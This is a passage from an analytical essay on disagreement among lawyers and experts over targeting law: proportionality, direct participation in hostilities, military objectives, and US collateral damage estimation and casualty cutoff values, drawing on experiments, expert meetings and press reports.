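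The lawyers' approval also depended on the legal test. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court held that a targeted killing must be suited to its aim, be the least harmful means available and do good that justifies the harm. The treaty rule on proportionality covers only the last requirement. The probability that the lawyers would approve an average plan was 75.9% on that requirement alone and 45.2% on the full test, which also asked whether the aim was worthy. (The article reports a drop of 24 points, but its percentages differ by almost 31.) Some drop was inevitable because the full test adds three requirements.

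When the lawyers then gave an overall verdict, the approval rate rose to 80.3%. On these estimates, roughly a third of them must have called a plan proportionate after rejecting it on at least one of the four questions. That is not necessarily inconsistent, because a lawyer applying the treaty rule needs only the last question. But the results do not support the hope that a longer checklist will keep politics out of the answer, since the political gap was, if anything, slightly wider on the full test and the overall verdict than on the single question.

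The plans were imaginary and the respondents had nothing at stake. The researchers think it plausible that facts would matter more, and politics less, in real decisions. They also note that views on counter-terrorism in Israel may be unusually strong, so the gap could be smaller in a country that is not fighting in neighbouring territory.

### Knowing how the attack turned out

Someone who reviews a strike afterwards usually knows how many people died. Knowing that a decision turned out badly can make people think worse of it even if it was reasonable at the time, which psychologists call outcome bias. *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) tested for this bias in laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience.

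*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) describes the design, in which participants read three invented cases, one modelled on a real attack near Kunduz in Afghanistan in September 2009. The Taliban had stolen two fuel trucks from NATO forces and got them stuck on a riverbank, and scores of local people came to siphon off the fuel. An American jet bombed the trucks at the request of German forces and killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. German prosecutors cleared the two officers who had called in the strike, because neither had known civilians were there.

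In each case, the researchers told some participants that civilians had died and others that none had. The other facts were identical, so the outcome should not have changed the verdict, but it did in all four groups: Israeli students with combat experience, Israeli students without it, students in Melbourne, and officers of the Australian Defence Force. The Israeli students with combat experience resisted the bias best, and the officers resisted it better than most. Furze does not mention whether any of the officers were lawyers.

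Broude and Levy write cautiously in their abstract that expertise "somewhat tempered" the bias, and that people with operational experience "may be less prone" to it than legal experts. Levy takes the ranking of the groups as a sign that experience helps people handle their biases. But former combat soldiers may instead be reluctant to condemn any commander, and people who approve nearly every attack will show little outcome bias because a bad outcome rarely changes their answer. To tell skill from leniency, one would need to know how often each group condemned the attacks that ended well. The groups also differed in age, country and training, so combat experience may not explain why one group was the least biased.

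Outcome bias leads the same expert to judge an attack differently depending on how it turned out, which is irrelevant at least when the case file already contains everything the attacker knew. In a real inquiry the file is usually incomplete, and a high death toll can be fair evidence that someone should have seen the crowd. An inquiry could have one reviewer judge the decision from the planning file alone, then have another use the outcome to examine whether the planners had missed something.

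Levy prefers training, and suggests exposing military reviewers, such as those who work for the Australian force's Inspector-General, to decisions that turned out well and others that turned out badly, perhaps with virtual reality to convey what the field is like. She also warns that experienced officers can be overconfident, and that commanders who expect others to judge them in hindsight may avoid risks they ought to take.

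Outcome bias can make reviewers disagree with the people who approved a strike without making them disagree with one another. If every member of a panel knows that ninety villagers died, the bias pushes all of them towards condemning the strike, and they may agree more than a panel that saw only the planning file. Unanimity after a disaster is therefore weaker evidence of a clear legal answer than it seems.

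### Drone imagery and other displays

Much of what a targeting team believes about a site comes from aerial video. *Above the law* (Krebs 2023) examines four American and Israeli operations in which the militaries themselves blamed attacks on civilians at least partly on misread images. In Kabul in August 2021, American forces watched a white Toyota for hours, mistook it for a car carrying a bomb, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In Gaza in July 2014, drone operators mistook a group of children for Hamas operatives, and the resulting attack killed four of them.

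Krebs describes several ways this can happen. A camera covers one area for a limited time, and viewers tend to forget what lies outside the frame. Infrared sensors work in the dark but do not show colour, so a red cross on a roof may be invisible. People who already suspect a car are likely to read its movements as confirmation. Because video looks like direct observation, viewers may not notice that they are interpreting it. In *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, an earlier essay for Articles of War, she argues that militaries often treat such images as objective when technical and psychological factors have distorted them.

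Krebs relies on case studies rather than an experiment. She chose operations that had gone wrong, so her cases can't be used to estimate how often drone video misleads a team or how often it prevents a mistake. She does not claim that commanders would do better without the video. But she cites a finding by Marusich and colleagues that more information, even when it is accurate and relevant, does not always improve decisions and can weaken a team's grasp of the situation. There are no figures for how much imagery changes legal judgments. An experiment could measure this by giving half of a group of lawyers a written description of a site and the other half the video.

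In 2017, Krebs ran a survey experiment on how a representative sample of the Israeli public reacted to legal language. Krebs (2020) argues that describing wartime events in legal terms provokes anger and denial instead of settling what happened. The respondents were not experts, and the experiment was not about images.

If imagery misleads people in the way Krebs describes, they are mistaken about the facts, and better information could correct the error. But as with outcome bias, the error may not show up as disagreement, because people watching the same screen can all make the same mistake. Krebs recommends, among other things, that teams make differences in interpretation more visible, so that a commander learns, for example, that one analyst saw a rifle where another saw a tripod.

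Newer experiments study software-generated displays. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes simulations in which participants deciding whether to use lethal force did not always take account of information from an AI system. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study of strike scenarios in which trust in AI varied with people's predispositions, the stakes they perceived and the information on the interface. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a close replica of an AI targeting aid to study its influence on decisions. These experiments concern trust and the use of force, and do not measure whether a lawyer's view of a strike's lawfulness would change with the display.

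### The missing study of military lawyers

No published experiment up to 2026 appears to have sampled serving military lawyers, or to have collected separate verdicts from several of them on the same target. The closest equivalent is a workshop at the US Naval War College, which Schmitt (2024) describes in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*. American judge advocates and uniformed legal advisers from Israel, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, all with long experience of advising on targets, worked through eight invented situations together with academics. The situations included a militia's food distribution network, command posts that had moved, tunnels and human shields, and some resembled cases that participants had faced.

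The workshop partly answered the old complaint that surveys give too little context, and two academics who had made it, Laurie Blank and Eric Jensen, took part. But its purpose was to analyse the law, not to measure disagreement. Schmitt described what he took to be the group's general approach and noted that one or more participants sometimes disagreed with the consensus. He did not report how many dissented, or on which targets. People who discuss a case before answering also influence one another, so even a count of the dissenters would have understated how much their first opinions differed. Organisers of a future workshop could easily fix this by having everyone write down an answer before the discussion starts.

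Other researchers have studied military lawyers or soldiers, but their work does not show how much military lawyers disagree. Jones (2021), in *Almost divine power*, draws on conversations with military lawyers, who told him how they weigh military considerations against human lives in split seconds. These interviews show how the lawyers understand their work, but the lawyers did not all judge the same case. Kimhi and Kasher (2017), in *Moral Dilemmas in Military Situations*, asked 357 Israelis, two-thirds of them regular or reserve combat soldiers and the rest students, how much force was acceptable against a wanted terrorist.

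Secrecy is the most obvious reason for the gap. The file on a real strike may reveal intelligence sources, weapons performance and rules of engagement, so outsiders cannot simply give old files to a new group of lawyers to judge. Secrecy hinders experiments less, because researchers can invent the cases, as the Naval War College did. An armed force might also have tested its own lawyers and classified the results.

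Even with invented cases, researchers need permission to approach serving lawyers, and an armed force has little to gain from giving it. If the results showed wide disagreement, critics and prosecutors would quote them. The Naval War College participants all spoke in a private capacity, which may have made it easier for them to take part. But Levy told Furze that the Australian Defence Force was very open to working with the researchers.

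Suitable participants are also few, since many military lawyers do not work on targeting. In a small force, a description such as "naval legal adviser with fifteen years' service" might identify one person, who would then have good reason to give the official answer.

A small sample of lawyers would make it hard to generalise to every army, but the measurement could still be useful. Thirty lawyers form 435 pairs, so if they all independently judged the same 20 cases, researchers could make 8,700 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons would overlap, but they would still show which cases divide people and whether some lawyers are consistently stricter than others. The researchers could also repeat a few cases months later, with the names changed and an irrelevant detail added. This would show whether lawyers give different answers to essentially the same case, which none of the existing experiments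 can observe directly.

The result of such a study is hard to predict. Military lawyers in one force share manuals, training and superiors, which should make their answers more alike than academics' answers. But officers share much of that too, and the American officers in the experiment by Statman and colleagues still disagreed widely.

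## Questions of law on which expert groups divide

Respondents in the experiments rarely had to say which deaths they counted when they called a strike disproportionate, so the results don't show how they read the law. Several groups of specialists have met to settle such questions, or at least to record their disagreements. Some of the disputes are about whether an army may attack a person or a building at all, and others are about what a commander must count as civilian harm or military advantage.

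### The groups and their records

The most detailed record is of a two-day meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Université Laval held in Quebec in June 2016. About 20 experts from 16 countries, with military, academic or government backgrounds, spoke in a personal capacity. Gisel reports their views in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* without names or vote counts, using phrases such as "several experts" and "one expert". Readers therefore cannot tell whether a lone dissenter was a serving military lawyer or a professor, or how many people stayed silent.

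The International Law Association's *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017) is the work of a 26-member study group, mostly academics, some of them former military lawyers. Working groups drafted papers on military objectives, proportionality and precautions. Three officers of the study group edited the papers, and every member could comment. At an earlier workshop, the members had failed to agree on several issues. They then dropped the broad question of how the law of armed conflict relates to other law, so the final report probably shows less disagreement than there was.

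The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) covers the law on cyber operations, including cyber attacks in war. A group of experts led by the American law professor Michael Schmitt wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. They adopted the rules by consensus and set out majority and minority views in the commentary. This method can hide disagreement about the rules, since experts may accept the same wording but interpret it differently.

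Emanuela-Chiara Gillard wrote the 2018 Chatham House report after consulting members of armed forces, and in it she argues for her own answers rather than recording a meeting. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* summarises those answers.

These four documents are not independent of one another. Gisel and Schmitt, for example, both belonged to the International Law Association's group. None of the documents draws on a sample of serving military lawyers, so they are better evidence of which disputes exist than of how many lawyers take each side.

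### Which people an army may attack

Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but the treaty does not define direct participation. The ICRC published guidance in 2009, after years of expert meetings. To count as direct participation under the guidance, an act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, must be meant to help one side against the other, and must normally cause the harm in a single step. Planting a roadside bomb counts, but assembling bombs in a workshop usually does not, because someone else still has to plant them. Critics, several of them former military lawyers, think bomb-making should count too. Some of the experts the ICRC had consulted withdrew their names before the guidance appeared.

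A similar dispute concerns membership of an armed group. The ICRC's guidance treats people as members of a group's fighting force only if their continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities. A full-time cook or fundraiser for the group therefore remains a civilian. The United States more broadly treats anyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group as a lawful target. Supporters of this view point out that an enemy may attack an ordinary army's cooks at any time, and see no reason to treat irregular groups better.

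Whether an armed group's cook is a civilian or a member of the group affects both distinction and proportionality. If he is a civilian, an army may not target him, and his death counts as civilian harm when it attacks the fighters he feeds. If he is a member, the army may attack him even while he sleeps, and his death does not count as civilian harm. Two lawyers who agree on who would die in a strike could therefore forecast different numbers of civilian deaths.

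A person's role is often unknown. The Protocol presumes that such a person is a civilian, but for years the United States denied that customary law contained this presumption. It dropped that position with the July 2023 change to its Law of War Manual. According to Modirzadeh's *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, the Defense Department presents the new section as its view of customary law.

The change narrowed the disagreement over whether the presumption exists, but not the one over how much information rebuts it. If analysts put the chance that a man on a roof is a fighter at 70%, a lawyer who requires only that he is more likely than not to be a fighter would allow the attack, and a lawyer who requires near certainty would not. Modirzadeh quotes two Army lawyers, Gail Curley and Paul Golden, who wrote in 2018 that their colleagues in Europe had yet to work out the right thresholds for identifying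 a target. They questioned whether a large war would call for anything more than "reasonable certainty".

### Which objects an army may attack

The best-known dispute over military objectives concerns objects that sustain the enemy's war economy without helping its forces to fight. The International Law Association's group requires a "proximate nexus" between the object and the fighting. Oil refineries, bridges and power grids can meet this test, but do not do so automatically. American military lawyers have long read the definition of a military objective more broadly. Modirzadeh quotes Charles Pede, then the US Army's top lawyer, and his colleague Peter Hayden, who would include, in appropriate cases, "objects that enable funding of adversary military operations".

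Suppose a country at war exports crude oil through a coastal terminal. None of the oil goes to its army, but the revenue pays a third of its soldiers' wages. A missile strike at night would wreck the pumps for months and kill nobody. Two lawyers agree on these facts. One argues that an army cannot keep fighting without pay, so the terminal contributes effectively to military action and cutting off the money offers a definite advantage. She advises that the strike is lawful. Her colleague argues that the link between exporting oil and fighting is too indirect, because someone must first sell the oil, fund the defence budget and pay the troops. He advises that the terminal is a civilian object and that attacking it would violate distinction even though nobody would die.

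The two lawyers would probably agree if the terminal also began to supply fuel for the army's trucks.

Lawyers also disagree about how much the second condition in the definition, a definite military advantage, adds to the first. Some argue that destroying an object that helps the enemy's military action almost automatically offers a definite advantage. The International Law Association's group rejected this for objects that matter because of their location, purpose or use. Its members split over objects that are military by nature, such as missile launchers. The group gave an internet router as an example of an object that might meet only the first condition. Military traffic may pass through it, but if a missile destroys it, the network reroutes the data and the attacker gains nothing. Schmitt's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026) likewise treats both conditions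 as necessary.

Most of the experts behind the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare thought that railway lines, bridges and factories could become military objectives "by nature" in some circumstances. The ICRC objected that an inherent quality cannot be temporary, and that such objects qualify, if at all, through their location, purpose or use. The classification can matter even if both sides agree that a particular bridge is a lawful target today. A lawyer who considers the bridge a military objective by nature, and who thinks the military advantage then follows almost automatically, has less reason to check whether destroying it would achieve anything.

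Many targets serve both soldiers and civilians. The experts in Quebec generally agreed that an attacker who bombs a power station or bridge must weigh the loss of its civilian use. One disagreed and would count only deaths, injuries and damage to other objects. On that view, destroying a radio mast that serves both an army and a city would involve no relevant harm if nobody was hurt, directly or indirectly, and nothing else was damaged. On the other experts' view, the attacker would also have to weigh the city's loss of radio service.

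The group also discussed a one-room building that sheltered 40 displaced people, where one soldier hid weapons and occasionally slept. Most experts thought the civilian use could make an attack disproportionate. One thought the military advantage was too slight to consider, and others doubted that the building was a military objective. These experts might all have advised against bombing the building, but for different reasons.

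### What counts as civilian harm

The proportionality rule covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, but does not specify how long after the attack they can occur. Bombing a power station may stop the pumps that clean a city's water, and children may die of cholera weeks later. Gisel finds growing agreement that such indirect harm is relevant, but no such agreement on how far to follow it. One proposal would count harm that occurs days or weeks after an attack, but not months or years after. Those who favour narrow limits point out that later harm also depends on how fast the enemy makes repairs, whether other states impose sanctions and where civilians go.

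Gillard rejects limits based on distance, time or the number of steps. In the account from EJIL: Talk!, the attacker must count harm that would not occur without the attack and that a reasonable person in the attacker's place should have foreseen. She excludes only harm caused by someone else's conduct rather than by the attack's physical effects. If the enemy shoots villagers in revenge for a strike, their deaths do not count. In Quebec, one expert thought a commander should consider such reprisals and ask whether the attacking force could hold the area afterwards. Others replied that this would make the attacker responsible for the enemy's crimes and might encourage more of them.

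Psychological injury caused a sharper split. The experts in Quebec agreed that fear and stress do not count, but disagreed about conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder. Several argued that "injury" now ordinarily includes mental injury, and that anyone could foresee lasting trauma from an explosion beside a kindergarten. Several others replied that the drafters of the 1977 treaty knew about war trauma and had not meant to include it, and that commanders cannot forecast it. The *Tallinn Manual* would include severe mental suffering comparable to injury.

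They also divided over displacement. Suppose an attacker warns a family to leave before destroying their house along with a target next door. The family survives but is now homeless. Some experts would count the displacement itself as civilian harm, while others would count it only if it was likely to lead to death or injury, for example in freezing weather. All of them would presumably count the damage to the house, so the disagreement would change the verdict only in a close case.

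When the enemy forces civilians to act as human shields, Gillard counts their deaths in the proportionality calculation because the attacker's bomb would kill them, even though the enemy put them in danger. The law professor Adil Haque warns soldiers in Just Security's *Proportionality and Doubt* that a superior may wrongly leave forced shields out. Other lawyers would include them but give their deaths less weight, so that the enemy does not benefit from breaking the law.

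Voluntary human shields are harder to classify. If eight people stand on a bridge to prevent an air strike, one lawyer may call this a political protest and count eight civilians. Another may say they are directly participating in hostilities by protecting a military objective, and count none. The disagreement about distinction then determines the answer on proportionality.

### What counts as military advantage

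The advantage must be "concrete and direct". The experts in Quebec agreed that it must be real, not merely hoped for. One of them wanted to borrow the test of a single causal step from the ICRC's guidance on direct participation. Several others objected that this would reduce a commander's judgment to counting. In their experience, commanders look at the entire situation, and an attack that offered no concrete and direct advantage would never go ahead because it would waste resources.

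A practical case showed how far apart these approaches can be. A force plans to capture a historic fort far from the front, where 30 to 40 enemy soldiers are resting. About a dozen civilians would die. The attackers could not hold the fort for long, but its capture would raise their side's morale and bring in recruits. One expert saw no military advantage. Another saw a small one, which would hardly justify the deaths unless the attack disorganised the enemy. Others thought that insurgents could gain a good deal by showing that they could beat a stronger army, although weighing that gain against the deaths would still be a close call. Most of the group refused to count prestige in itself as a military advantage.

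Experts also disagree about whether the attacker's safety is part of the military advantage. Most of those in Quebec would count it when troops are under fire. Destroying a tank that is about to shoot at them gives a greater advantage than destroying the same tank while it is parked, so it can justify more civilian harm. Many would not count it in a planned attack, because the troops would be safest if the attack never took place. They also feared that a commander could justify more civilian deaths by sending more soldiers into danger. A few would count it in every attack, and one would never count it, since soldiers accept risks that they may not pass on to civilians.

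One of the experts used NATO's decision to bomb from high altitude during the 1999 Kosovo campaign to illustrate the problem. Suppose two lawyers agree that destroying a radar station would justify at most five civilian deaths. If the pilot flies low, the expected toll is five, but the pilot may be shot down. If the pilot flies high, the pilot is safe, but the bombing is less accurate and the expected toll rises to seven.

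One lawyer argues that an attack gains less if the attacker loses an aircraft and its pilot. She therefore adds the pilot's safety to the value of the radar station and concludes that seven deaths are not excessive. She could cite Australia and New Zealand, which declared when they joined the Protocol that military advantage includes the security of attacking forces. Her colleague replies that the enemy loses the same radar station whichever way the pilot flies. He doesn't count the pilot's safety, because it is a gain only in comparison with a riskier plan that nobody has to carry out. He concludes that seven deaths are excessive and tells the pilot to fly low or not attack.

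The expert who proposed the example counts the safety of troops in most other attacks, but agreed with the colleague that it should not count in this one. In the situation they considered, most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts also refused to count the preservation of the attacker's own forces and capabilities.

Lawyers must also decide whether to measure the advantage of a single strike or of a whole operation. Many states declared on joining the Protocol that they would consider "the attack as a whole". Suppose an army wants to destroy six command posts, each of which can take over from the others, and expects four civilian deaths at each. Destroying one post achieves little, so a lawyer who assesses each strike separately may find four deaths excessive and stop the operation. A lawyer who assesses the whole operation would compare 24 deaths with the advantage of paralysing the enemy's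 command, and might approve all six strikes.

The EJIL: Talk! account argues that attackers must assess military advantage and civilian harm over the same scope. If a planner weighed the paralysis of the whole command against the four deaths at each post separately, the same gain would justify six groups of deaths. The experts in Quebec made a similar point about cumulative harm. They also required the operation to have defined limits, and some warned against counting victory in the war as the advantage, because almost any civilian harm would seem small by comparison.

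Finally, commenters on the EJIL: Talk! article disagreed about how to count harm that may not happen. Suppose there is a 51% chance that a house contains only enemy fighters and a 49% chance that 30 civilians are there too. One reader, who wrote as someone familiar with targeting, argued that attackers must consider the outcome they believe is likely, which here means no civilian deaths. Gillard would include the less likely outcome but give it less weight. If the weight equals the probability, the forecast is 0.49 × 30, or about 15 deaths. Haque objected that the reader's approach could permit an attack with a 49% chance of grossly excessive harm. He also asked what legal basis Gillard had for giving the less likely outcome less weight.

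The reader had never encountered Gillard's method in deliberate targeting. In Quebec, however, some experts already discounted military advantage this way, treating a 50% chance of killing a commander as worth less than a certainty. They thought the same reasoning applied to the chance that civilians were present.

### How readings change

The US Defense Department has also changed its position on civilians who knowingly work in places such as munitions factories. The June 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual did not treat harm to these workers as barring an attack under the proportionality rule. The experts in Quebec disagreed with this position a year later. In December 2016 the department amended the manual to require commanders to consider such workers unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. If a factory strike would kill 60 workers who were taking no direct part, a lawyer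 who followed the manual could have left all 60 out of the proportionality assessment in 2015 but would have had to include them in 2017.

That amendment and the 2023 presumption both strengthened the protection of civilians, but some American military lawyers have meanwhile been pushing for less protection. Modirzadeh studied this movement through military publications, doctrine and conversations with current and former legal advisers from the United States and allied forces. The lawyers she describes are preparing for "large-scale combat operations", meaning a war against an equal adversary such as China, in which communications fail, targets move quickly and casualties are enormous.

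Pede and Hayden set out the problem as these lawyers see it in an influential 2021 article. An Army study had identified 17 gaps in the force's readiness for conventional war after two decades of counterterrorism. They added an eighteenth, between what the law requires and what soldiers and the public have come to expect. During those decades, American forces could often watch a target for hours, and their rules of engagement were frequently stricter than the law. Pede and Hayden fear that people now mistake these policies for law, and that commanders will hesitate when delay could lose a battle.

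The lawyers in this movement accept the core rules but want to remove much of what has been added to them. Junior commanders would have less information when deciding whether a target was lawful, and their decisions would not go through central legal review. Commanders would still have to take feasible precautions, but they would consider fewer precautions feasible. Modirzadeh finds that in some arguments about proportionality, national survival counts as part of the military advantage. Some of the experts in Quebec had warned against this reasoning, because the justice or importance of a war does not determine whether one attack in it is proportionate.

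A later article by two generals and an Army lawyer illustrates what they want to change with a fictional officer, Major Casey. He must decide whether to strike weapons hidden in what appear to be apartment buildings. He has lost contact with his headquarters and cannot reach his lawyer. The strike might kill tens of civilians, perhaps a hundred. He concludes it is lawful but hesitates, because he remembers the criticism that followed civilian deaths in Afghanistan. The three see his hesitation as a habit that training should correct, but other lawyers might see it as a sign that he doubts his own judgment of proportionality.

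Some of the military lawyers Modirzadeh spoke to rejected her account, saying that separating law from policy was a return to basics. She acknowledges that she has also warned against confusing the two. Some senior officials described the movement's supporters as overzealous outliers, but she replies that its ideas are spreading through training and doctrine. She did not survey military lawyers, so her evidence shows that an organised group is arguing for a narrower reading, but not how many lawyers have adopted it.

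It is also hard to say how much any change in lawyers' advice reflects a change in how they read the law. A lawyer might have told a commander in 2012 that a strike was lawful but that the rules of engagement forbade it, and might approve the same strike under looser rules today. Her advice would have changed, but not her reading of proportionality. If she also came to think that fewer precautions were feasible, or that less information was enough to identify a target, her reading of the law would have changed too. Someone who saw only her final approvals and refusals could not tell whether it had.

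### Agreement at the core

Many specialists would reply that the law is mostly settled and these disputes are marginal. Nobody in these groups defended deliberate attacks on civilians or doubted that the proportionality rule exists. The experts in Quebec also agreed that the advantage weighed against civilian harm must be military, that any benefit from frightening enemy civilians does not count toward it, and that the deaths of civilian arms workers count as part of the harm.

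The experts could also agree on a difficult case. In one scenario, a commander had ruled out bombing a command post in a civilian building because the harm would be excessive, and had sent special forces instead. The enemy then discovered the raid, which put the troops in much greater danger. Several experts thought bombing the building would still be disproportionate because calling off the raid would protect the troops just as well, and no expert argued the opposite.

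Gillard gives a clear case at each end of the scale. Bombing a single fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive, while bombing an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing a field would not. When she asked members of armed forces for real examples of excessive expected harm, they could not give any, because the information was secret and their own policies often ruled out attacks well before the legal limit. Experts therefore agree on the clear cases, but there is little public evidence of how many actual decisions are that clear. Disputed targets, such as power stations, bomb makers and fighters in apartment blocks, are common in modern wars.

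Even experts who agree that a case is borderline may disagree about whether the commander may attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol can support either answer. One passage gives commanders "a fairly broad margin of judgment", which suggests that a reasonable commander may attack. According to another, the interests of civilians should prevail when there is reason for hesitation.

Haque takes the more cautious view and defends it by comparing two attacks. In the first, the attacker suspects the people near a target are fighters but has serious doubts, and their deaths would be excessive if they were civilians. The attacker must presume they are civilians and hold fire. In the second, the attacker knows the people are civilians but cannot tell whether their deaths would be excessive. Haque sees no reason to permit the second attack when the law forbids the first, since the second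 is certain to kill civilians.

His rule would make commanders more careful, but it would not necessarily make them agree, because they might not see the same cases as borderline. In the experiment by Statman and colleagues, academics set such different limits for the same headquarters that many of them would probably not have had doubts about the same strikes.

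## Collateral damage estimation and what it leaves to judgment

Two lawyers may accept the same forecast of ten civilian deaths and still disagree about whether that number would be excessive. Armed forces try to standardise such forecasts. The United States publicly described its method in detail in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), but a classified version has since replaced this instruction, so some details may be out of date. Trained targeting analysts make the forecasts, not lawyers, and the people who have publicly assessed their work are mostly researchers, campaigners and retired officers.

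### Five questions and five levels

The method starts from five questions. Has the force positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon's effects? Could the force spare them and still achieve the mission by using a different weapon, or by using the same weapon differently? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause? Is the harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

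The analyst works through up to five levels and normally stops once the estimate is "low". At each of the first four, the analyst uses a radius from a restricted table to draw a hazard area around the target, then checks whether anything civilian lies inside.

Level 1 uses one radius, large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. Level 2 considers only precision-guided weapons, and Level 3 considers the particular weapon and fuse. At Level 4, the analyst considers what the neighbouring buildings are made of. Bombs must also have a delayed fuse, so that they explode underground or inside the target, which absorbs most of the fragments. The hazard area generally shrinks with each level, but the force has less freedom in how it attacks.

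A "low" estimate still allows some risk. At the first three levels, the radius marks the distance at which a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, the limit is very slight structural damage to nearby buildings.

If civilian buildings remain inside the hazard area even then, the analyst estimates casualties at Level 5. Some targets go there automatically, including any that also serve civilians. The calculation for each building is:

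*casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The number of people comes from a regional table of building types, including homes, schools, hospitals and shops, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors near a guided bomb with a delayed fuse, it is 1 if any part of their building lies in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer half.

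Suppose a block of flats near an enemy command post has 9,600 square feet of floor space, half of it within the hazard area but entirely in that area's outer half. The public version of the population table is blank, so assume five people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day. The forecast for a night attack is 4.8 × 5 × 0.25, or six casualties. For a day attack it is 2.4, which the analyst rounds up to three. The commander receives both numbers, along with the weapon and fuse used to calculate them. Casualties include injured people under the instruction's glossary, although press reports often treat these numbers as deaths.

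### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several things the method does not cover. It assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, and secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off a hidden weapons store. Tank guns, machine guns and most aircraft cannon need no formal estimate. When time is short, a forward observer or aircrew may make a rougher estimate and report it by voice.

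The method also assesses one target at a time, so it can give a low estimate for every strike in a campaign that ruins a city. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the coalition that fought Islamic State in Raqqa in 2017 considered the casualty risk of each strike closely but largely ignored the long-term effect on civilian livelihoods, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022).

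Analysts follow set instructions on some of the legal questions that divide experts. They count forced human shields and shields whose status is unknown in full, and they treat everyone inside a target with both military and civilian uses as a civilian. Two analysts who disagree about the law should therefore produce the same count.

The Joint Chiefs warn that the resulting values do not "constitute ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data", and that other considerations may outweigh them. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly presents estimation as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

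### Casualty cutoff values

Until 2018, American forces compared the forecast with a casualty cutoff value. If the forecast was no higher than the cutoff, the commander in charge could approve the strike. If it was higher, the decision went up the chain of command. Under the 2015 instruction, it went as far as the defense secretary or the president unless they had delegated that authority. With a cutoff of five, the commander in the example could have bombed the command post by day but would have needed permission to do it at night.

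Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, traces these numbers to the first day of the war in Afghanistan. He told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that an armed drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar, but a lawyer at a military headquarters in Florida stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set numbers in advance, so that a commander with a cutoff of six who saw four people could strike without arguing with a lawyer.

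The lawyer may remember that day differently, but by Gersten's account the two sides disagreed about who the four people were. A cutoff of six would not have settled that. The commander could have attacked without knowing, provided he thought attacking Omar justified four civilian deaths.

Official figures for these values are rare. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* quotes one from the military's report on a strike at Hatra in Iraq, "NCV = 0", where NCV is the cutoff. Most other figures come from former officers or the press. JURIST's commentary *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* reports a limit that Israel's military set for Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

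| War or target | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Press report (Defense Daily) |
| Osama bin Laden | 30 | Gersten's recollection |
| Low-level commander | Usually 0 | Gersten's recollection |
| Islamic State, strike at Hatra | 0 | Official report, quoted by BuzzFeed News |
| Islamic State, most targets until late 2016 | 0 | Press report (Defense Daily) |
| Islamic State, single strikes in 2015–16 | 14 or 15, on request | Gersten's recollection |
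| Gaza, from October 2023 | Up to 20 | Commentary (JURIST) |

Gersten gives no general value for Afghanistan. The date the rules against Islamic State changed is also uncertain, because Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) described a higher tolerance as early as that April.

The numbers are not directly comparable, because how permissive a cutoff is depends on the rank of the officer it applies to. The Israeli limit reportedly covered mid-level commanders. Letting a major risk 20 civilian lives without higher approval is more permissive than giving the same authority to a general commanding a whole theatre of war.

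None of these values is a legal limit. The Joint Chiefs leave them to the defense secretary, the president and senior commanders, who set them in the rules of engagement for each operation. A strike above the cutoff can be lawful, and one below it can still break the proportionality rule, as it would if a commander with a cutoff of 20 expected to kill 15 civilians to kill one sentry. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Defense Daily that the cutoff of zero went far beyond what international law requires, prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

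Gersten also said that when he needed to exceed the cutoff, he would call General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, sometimes in the middle of the night, and ask for authority to risk 14 or 15 casualties. By his account, Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. If so, the cutoff did not block any of the strikes Gersten asked for, though it may have discouraged other officers from asking.

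Some critics have called the use of cutoff values a war crime. In *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, Graham (2018) argues that this charge fails because of what the Rome Statute requires prosecutors to prove about the commander's state of mind, an argument that concerns only criminal liability.

The Pentagon removed cutoff values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that they were neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch disagreed, arguing that having to choose a number had forced officials to discuss how much harm they would accept. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to less civilian harm. The article gives no figures to support this, and the comparison is difficult because commanders may raise the cutoffs just as the fighting moves into crowded cities.

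### Forecasts and outcomes

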